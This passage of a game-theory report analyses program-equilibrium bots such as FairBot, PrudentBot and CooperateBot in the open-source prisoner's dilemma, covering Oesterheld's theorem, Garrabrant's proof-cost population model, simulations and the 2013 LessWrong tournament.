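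c = ε + (1 − ε)²c, so c = 1/(2 − ε).

With ε = 0.1, the program cooperates with its copy only 53% of the time. A smaller ε doesn't help, because although each test fails less often, the chain contains more tests. As ε approaches 0, this rate falls to 50%.

### PrudentBot with a tolerance

The original PrudentBot has the same problem with random cooperation. It requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot doesn't always do so. Oesterheld therefore generalised PrudentBot to a program called PB_θ, which cooperates exactly when

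- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PB_θ, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

The original PrudentBot is the case θ = 1. If θ = 0, the second condition always holds and the program is FairBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition for every θ above 0.

To let PA reason about random programs, Oesterheld gives each program an endless string of random bits as an extra input. With ε = 1/8, for example, the ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate when the first three bits are all 0 and otherwise run its opponent. Against DefectBot, it defects for seven of the eight possible values of those bits, so PA can prove case by case that it defects with probability 7/8.

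Proposition 10 in Oesterheld's paper gives the result of a match between PB_θ and the ε-grounded FairBot. Take ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9, which is just enough to pass. The rest follows from Löb's theorem:

1. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then PB_θ cooperates, because its second condition already holds.
2. If PB_θ cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, since it either cooperates at random or copies PB_θ.
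3. PA can prove both of these steps, so it proves that if the ε-grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it does.

Both programs cooperate and get 2 points. (As printed, the proposition counts θ = 1 − ε among the cases where PB_θ defects, but its proof and the paper's main theorem give cooperation.)

With θ = 0.95, the ε-grounded FairBot fails the test, so PB_θ always defects against it. The ε-grounded FairBot copies the defection nine times out of ten and cooperates the rest of the time. PB_θ's expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and its opponent's is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

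| Program playing the ε-grounded FairBot (ε = 0.1) | Its move | ε-grounded FairBot's move | Its payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB_θ with θ = 0.9 | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| PB_θ with θ = 0.95 | D | C with probability 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Original PrudentBot | D | C with probability 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| DefectBot | D | C with probability 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The programmer of the ε-grounded FairBot could make it pass the stricter test by lowering ε to 0.05, which doubles the average number of runs to 20. But it fails the original PrudentBot's test at any ε above 0.

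### The compatibility theorem

Oesterheld's main theorem covers four programs: FairBot, CIMCIC, PB_θ and the ε-grounded FairBot. If θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of them cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program. Oesterheld proves this for ε up to ⅔, using payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With the payoffs used here, the upper limit on ε is ½, because above that DefectBot would get more than 2 points from the ε-grounded FairBot.

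The theorem means that programmers don't have to agree on whether to use proofs or simulations. CliqueBot, by contrast, defects against all four programs, and they defect against it, except that the ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates at random.

PB_θ tolerates randomness only in how the opponent treats DefectBot. It requires a proof that the opponent will certainly cooperate with PB_θ, so it is unexploitable for every θ. If an opponent cooperated with it only 95% of the time, PB_θ would always defect. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said it was unclear how robust a program should be to a partner that defects slightly more often, or how severely it should punish that partner.

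Critch, Dennis and Russell also describe a version of FairBot with a tolerance, which cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When q = 0.95 and the two programs' random choices are independent, two copies both cooperate about 90% of the time and get 1.95 points each on average. However, the program sometimes cooperates when its partner defects.

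### Cooperators that the tolerance spares

PB_θ's tolerance also makes it cooperate with some programs it could exploit. Consider a program that defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9 and always cooperates with every other program, whatever they do. The original PrudentBot defects against it because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, and gets 3 points, whereas PB_θ with θ = 0.9 cooperates and gets 2.

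Even with this tolerance, PB_θ defects against a program that cooperates with everyone 90% of the time, because PB_θ can't prove that the program will cooperate with it. PB_θ gets 2.8 points on average by defecting.

PB_θ with θ = 0.9 scores 0.8 points more than the original PrudentBot against each ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1, and 1 point less against each unconditional partner that it spares because of the tolerance. If their scores differ only against these opponents, the tolerance raises the total score when there are more than five such FairBots for every four spared programs.

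## When exploiting pays: mixed populations and tournaments

PrudentBot scores more than FairBot only if it meets enough CooperateBots. So far we have treated their number as fixed, but people choose their programs with other people's programs in mind, so the mix of opponents depends on those choices. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, modelled this choice by penalizing programs for their reasoning.

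### A price on proofs

In Garrabrant's model, a program loses ε for each level of depth. Its depth is the number of boxes nested inside each other in its formula, or the depth of the deepest program it tests its opponent against, whichever is larger. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing because they don't prove anything. FairBot has one box, so it loses ε. PrudentBot loses 2ε because its test against DefectBot assumes that PA is consistent, which puts one box inside another.

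If we subtract these costs from the usual payoffs, with ε = 0.1, the program at the start of each row gets the following scores.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Two FairBots get 1.9 each. If one player switches to CooperateBot, the remaining FairBot still cooperates, and the player who switched gets 2 by avoiding the deduction for a proof. So two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium, however small ε is. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, which is also the best reply to itself. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation with a smaller deduction for proofs. If each player has to choose a single one of these four programs, the only equilibrium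 is mutual defection.

### A mixture that cooperates

Players can also choose a program at random. Let c, d, f and p be the probabilities that the opponent is CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. The expected scores are:

- CooperateBot: 2c + 2f
- DefectBot: 1 + 2c
- FairBot: 2 − d − ε
- PrudentBot: 2 + c − d − 2ε

A player who mixes several programs must expect the same score from each, or they would drop the worse ones. For a mixture without DefectBot, d is 0, and the shares follow from two comparisons:

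1. FairBot and PrudentBot score the same when c = ε. The extra point that PrudentBot takes from each CooperateBot then exactly covers its extra cost.
2. Without DefectBots, CooperateBot's score is 2 − 2p. This equals FairBot's 2 − ε when p = ε/2. CooperateBot then loses as much to PrudentBots as it saves on proofs.

FairBot makes up the remaining 1 − 3ε/2. Every program in the mixture earns 2 − ε, exactly what two FairBots would get.

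With ε = 0.1, the mixture is 10% CooperateBot, 5% PrudentBot and 85% FairBot. We can check each score:

- CooperateBot: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- FairBot: 2 − 0.1 = 1.9
- PrudentBot: 2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.9
- DefectBot: 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2

A player who switched to DefectBot would therefore lose 0.7 points. In general, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε, which is less than 2 − ε when ε is below ⅓.

Garrabrant also proved that no other modal agent does better against this mixture when ε is small. PrudentBot already gets the most that any program can get from each of the three, so a better agent would have to do the same at a depth of 1. In particular, it would have to exploit CooperateBot and still win FairBot's cooperation. The level table shows that this is impossible:

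1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent does, so the agent must cooperate with FairBot at every level, including level 1.
2. At level 1, the agent's boxes depend only on level 0, where FairBot cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does. So the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot at level 1.
3. An agent of depth 1 has no box inside another box, and CooperateBot's moves never change. The agent's move against CooperateBot is therefore the same at every level from 1 up, and it cooperates.

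### The equilibria with little or no cooperation

Two other equilibria are much worse. In one, both players always submit DefectBot and get 1 point each. In the other, each submits DefectBot with probability 1 − ε and FairBot with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, a FairBot meets another FairBot a tenth of the time and gains 1 point when it does. On average, this gain just offsets the penalty for its proofs, so both players still average 1 point.

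If ε is below ¼, these are the only other equilibria among the four programs:

1. Suppose a player mixes CooperateBot and DefectBot. Their scores are equal only if the opponent submits FairBot exactly half the time. PrudentBot then beats DefectBot by at least ½ − 2ε, so the player should switch to it.
2. If neither player ever submits CooperateBot, PrudentBot earns no more than FairBot and costs more. Only DefectBot and FairBot remain, which gives the two equilibria above.
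3. Suppose only one player submits CooperateBot. That player has no use for PrudentBot and, by line 1, doesn't submit DefectBot, so they can mix only CooperateBot and FairBot. The other player then does better with CooperateBot than with FairBot, and since they don't submit CooperateBot, they must be using DefectBot and PrudentBot. But CooperateBot gets 0 from both of those, so the first player should not submit it either.
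4. If both players submit CooperateBot, neither submits DefectBot. Each must meet some FairBots, or DefectBot would beat CooperateBot, and some PrudentBots, or CooperateBot would beat FairBot. This leaves only the cooperative mixture.

A reader found one more equilibrium for ε between ¼ and ⅓. It uses all four programs and earns each player 1 + 2ε, which is less than the cooperative mixture earns.

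### From FairBot to CooperateBot to PrudentBot

Garrabrant simulated a large population of the four programs in which each type grows in proportion to its size and its average score. A population of DefectBots is stable, because a few FairBots meet each other too rarely to make up for their losses. The cooperative mixture is an unstable equilibrium. After a small disturbance, the programs' shares of the population spiral slowly away from it instead of settling back.

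They don't spiral into defection, however. For small ε and almost every starting mixture, the population went round a large cycle:

1. Nearly all the programs are FairBots. CooperateBots save the cost of proofs, so their share slowly rises.
2. Once CooperateBots are common enough, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them.
3. CooperateBots decline, so PrudentBots no longer earn back their extra cost, and FairBots replace them.

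DefectBots stayed rare throughout. The range of starting mixtures that ended in universal defection also shrank as ε got smaller.

We can see why from the scores in a population of CooperateBots and FairBots, again with ε = 0.1.

| Share of CooperateBots | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.85 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
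| 60% | 2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

PrudentBot overtakes FairBot when CooperateBots reach 10% of the population, and overtakes CooperateBot at 20%. DefectBot doesn't overtake either of them until CooperateBots reach 45%. PrudentBots therefore spread first and reduce the number of CooperateBots before DefectBots can gain from exploiting them. Without PrudentBot, CooperateBots can keep replacing FairBots until DefectBot has the highest score. Under the same growth rule, almost any starting mixture of only FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots ends in universal defection.

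This gives Danielson's argument about exploiters and their victims a mechanism it lacked for single matches, because low scores here reduce the number of CooperateBots. Garrabrant described CooperateBots as defecting against FairBots, in the sense that they won't give up points to punish bad actors. FairBots similarly won't give up points to punish those who don't punish. PrudentBots score enough against CooperateBots that there is no need for further bots to punish the FairBots, others to punish those bots, and so on.

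In a second simulation, the population began with a few programs of each type. Newcomers then entered one at a time, and each permanently became the type that would score best against those already there. Unless the population began with very few FairBots or PrudentBots, the newcomers became only FairBots, PrudentBots and CooperateBots.

The simulations cover only the four types, and Garrabrant did not prove that the cycle must occur. He believed, but had not proved, that DefectBot is the only equilibrium in single programs when players can submit any modal agent. The simulations also leave out programs that punish others for exploiting CooperateBot. In the cooperative mixture, PrudentBot only matches FairBot's score, so even a few such punishers would make it score less than FairBot unless the share of CooperateBots rose.

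The model's penalty for proofs is also debatable. FairBot loses ε whether it faces CooperateBot or another FairBot, although the proof about CooperateBot is much shorter. One reader suggested basing the penalty on the proof's length, or on the time needed to find and check it. That would lower FairBots' penalty against CooperateBots and change the shares, which depend on the exact penalties.

### Populations that reason for free

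Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight programs with no penalty for reasoning. The programs included CooperateBot, DefectBot, a FairBot with a limited proof search, and a tit-for-tat program that plays whatever move its opponent plays against CooperateBot. Each program earned 2 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for exploiting its opponent, as in this report, but 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

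All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. CooperateBots survived in 962 of them, almost always alongside both FairBots and tit-for-tat programs. The programs that exploit CooperateBot died out, including two that exploit it by testing how their opponents play against DefectBot.

CooperateBots survive because the three remaining types all cooperate with each other and get 2 points whatever their shares of the population. FairBot loses no points for its proofs, so CooperateBot has no advantage that would make it spread. The share of CooperateBots in such an equilibrium can still be at most two-thirds. DefectBot gets 3 points from each CooperateBot and nothing from the others, so above that limit it would average more than 2. With this report's payoffs, the limit would be one half.

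PrudentBot was not among the eight programs. If we added a version that cooperates with the limited FairBot, it would gain 1 point from each CooperateBot and lose 2 against each tit-for-tat program, which defects against it because it exploits CooperateBot. It would therefore spread only where CooperateBots outnumber tit-for-tat programs by more than two to one.

Some cooperators can also help DefectBot at FairBot's expense. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulation with two extra programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except the limited FairBot. DefectBot gets 3 points from this program and FairBot gets 0. Full cooperation then emerged in 97.5% of populations rather than all, and some populations stayed close to universal defection for a very long time. The limited PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues separately analysed also exploits this program, so it could compete with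 DefectBot for those points.

### Three CooperateBots in a tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on LessWrong for programs written in the programming language Scheme. The programs read each other's code, and each played one match against every other entry. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries, three of which were CooperateBots.

At least two entrants had a reason for submitting a CooperateBot. One had seen that most of the public discussion was about enforcing cooperation, and guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but perhaps not with each other. Another had simulated the competition using strategies that people had proposed, and found that CooperateBot did fairly well because many of them tested whether their opponent cooperated with a CooperateBot.

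The guess was wrong. The three CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28 points, while the winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39. Since all three behaved identically, their scores differed only by luck. One participant therefore ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores. The CooperateBots each averaged about 26 points and took 16th to 18th place.

The next table shows how some of the other entries treated them. We know what the programs by caa, Devin Bayer and skepsci did because Duclaux and colleagues later transcribed them.

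| Author of entry | Average score | Place | Treatment of CooperateBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 37.08 | 1 | Cooperated |
| selbram | 36.15 | 2 | Defected |
| Margaret Sy | 34.95 | 3 | Defected at random, about 80% of the time |
| BloodyShrimp | 34.37 | 4 | Cooperated |
| caa | 31.06 | 8 | Cooperated |
| Devin Bayer | 28.75 | 10 | Defected after a test against DefectBot |
| HonoreDB | 26.43 | 15 | Defected after a test against DefectBot |
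| skepsci | 24.94 | 20 | Defected after a test against DefectBot |

Exploiting the CooperateBots had no clear effect on rank. With the payoffs used here, a program gains at most 3 points by exploiting all three instead of cooperating with them, while average scores ranged from about 24 to 37.

The three programs that used PrudentBot's test ran their opponents against a DefectBot instead of looking for a proof. HonoreDB's program ran each opponent against a disguised DefectBot twice and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise it copied the opponent's move. The test identified the CooperateBots, but these programs lacked PrudentBot's other requirement, a proof that the opponent would cooperate with it. Skepsci's program cooperated with every opponent that defected against DefectBot, including DefectBot itself. HonoreDB's cooperated with selbram's program, which defected in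 every match of the original tournament.

Selbram meant to write a program that copied its opponent's move but defected against programs that didn't properly simulate their opponents, such as CooperateBots and random programs. Selbram had expected many more copying programs and more mutual cooperation. In practice the entry behaved like DefectBot and came second because several other entries cooperated with a defector.

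The top three entries in the original tournament moved at random without reading their opponents' code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) attributes this to the fragility of program analysis. A random opponent may cooperate when simulated and then defect in the actual match. The random programs were also lucky, since Quinn's and selbram's entries both finished above all of them over the 100 further runs.

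### Sparing CooperateBot in order to exploit others

Quinn's entry had the highest average even though it cooperated with the CooperateBots, giving up the extra points it would have earned by defecting against them. It defected against every other entry. Quinn explained that this was meant to trick JusticeBots, the entrants' name for programs like Watson Ladd's that judged opponents by how they treated a CooperateBot. Quinn had good reason to expect some, since the sample entry in the announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, was one.

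Suppose there are c CooperateBots and j JusticeBots. A program that exploits the CooperateBots makes the JusticeBots defect, so if it defects against them too, it scores 3c + j. A program that cooperates with the CooperateBots and exploits the JusticeBots scores 2c + 3j. The second total is higher whenever there is more than one JusticeBot for every two CooperateBots. For example, with three CooperateBots and two JusticeBots, the totals are 11 and 12.

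The trick wouldn't work on a FairBot that also requires its opponent to cooperate with CooperateBot. Quinn's program gave up any chance of mutual cooperation with other conditional cooperators, but this was a small loss in 2013 because few entries achieved it.

An entrant called nshepperd considered a program much closer to PrudentBot, which would have cooperated with an opponent that would cooperate in return and would defect against DefectBot. But nshepperd removed the DefectBot test because exploiting CooperateBots would make JusticeBots defect, and regretted this when three CooperateBots were entered. The entry came 14th, mainly because of a programming error that made it crash when it simulated certain opponents.

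Filan took part in a later tournament on Manifold, a prediction-market site, where programs had to be short and fast. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that would, on its own, mean "I will cooperate with you", and cooperated if they found it. Programs that use this rule cooperate with any CooperateBot that contains the text instead of exploiting it, and a defector can get them to cooperate by including the text where it has no effect. Filan conceded that the rule doesn't quite make sense, but thought such shortcuts were better than nothing for programs that couldn't do much computation.

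Language models may offer a better way to recognise exploiters from their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.
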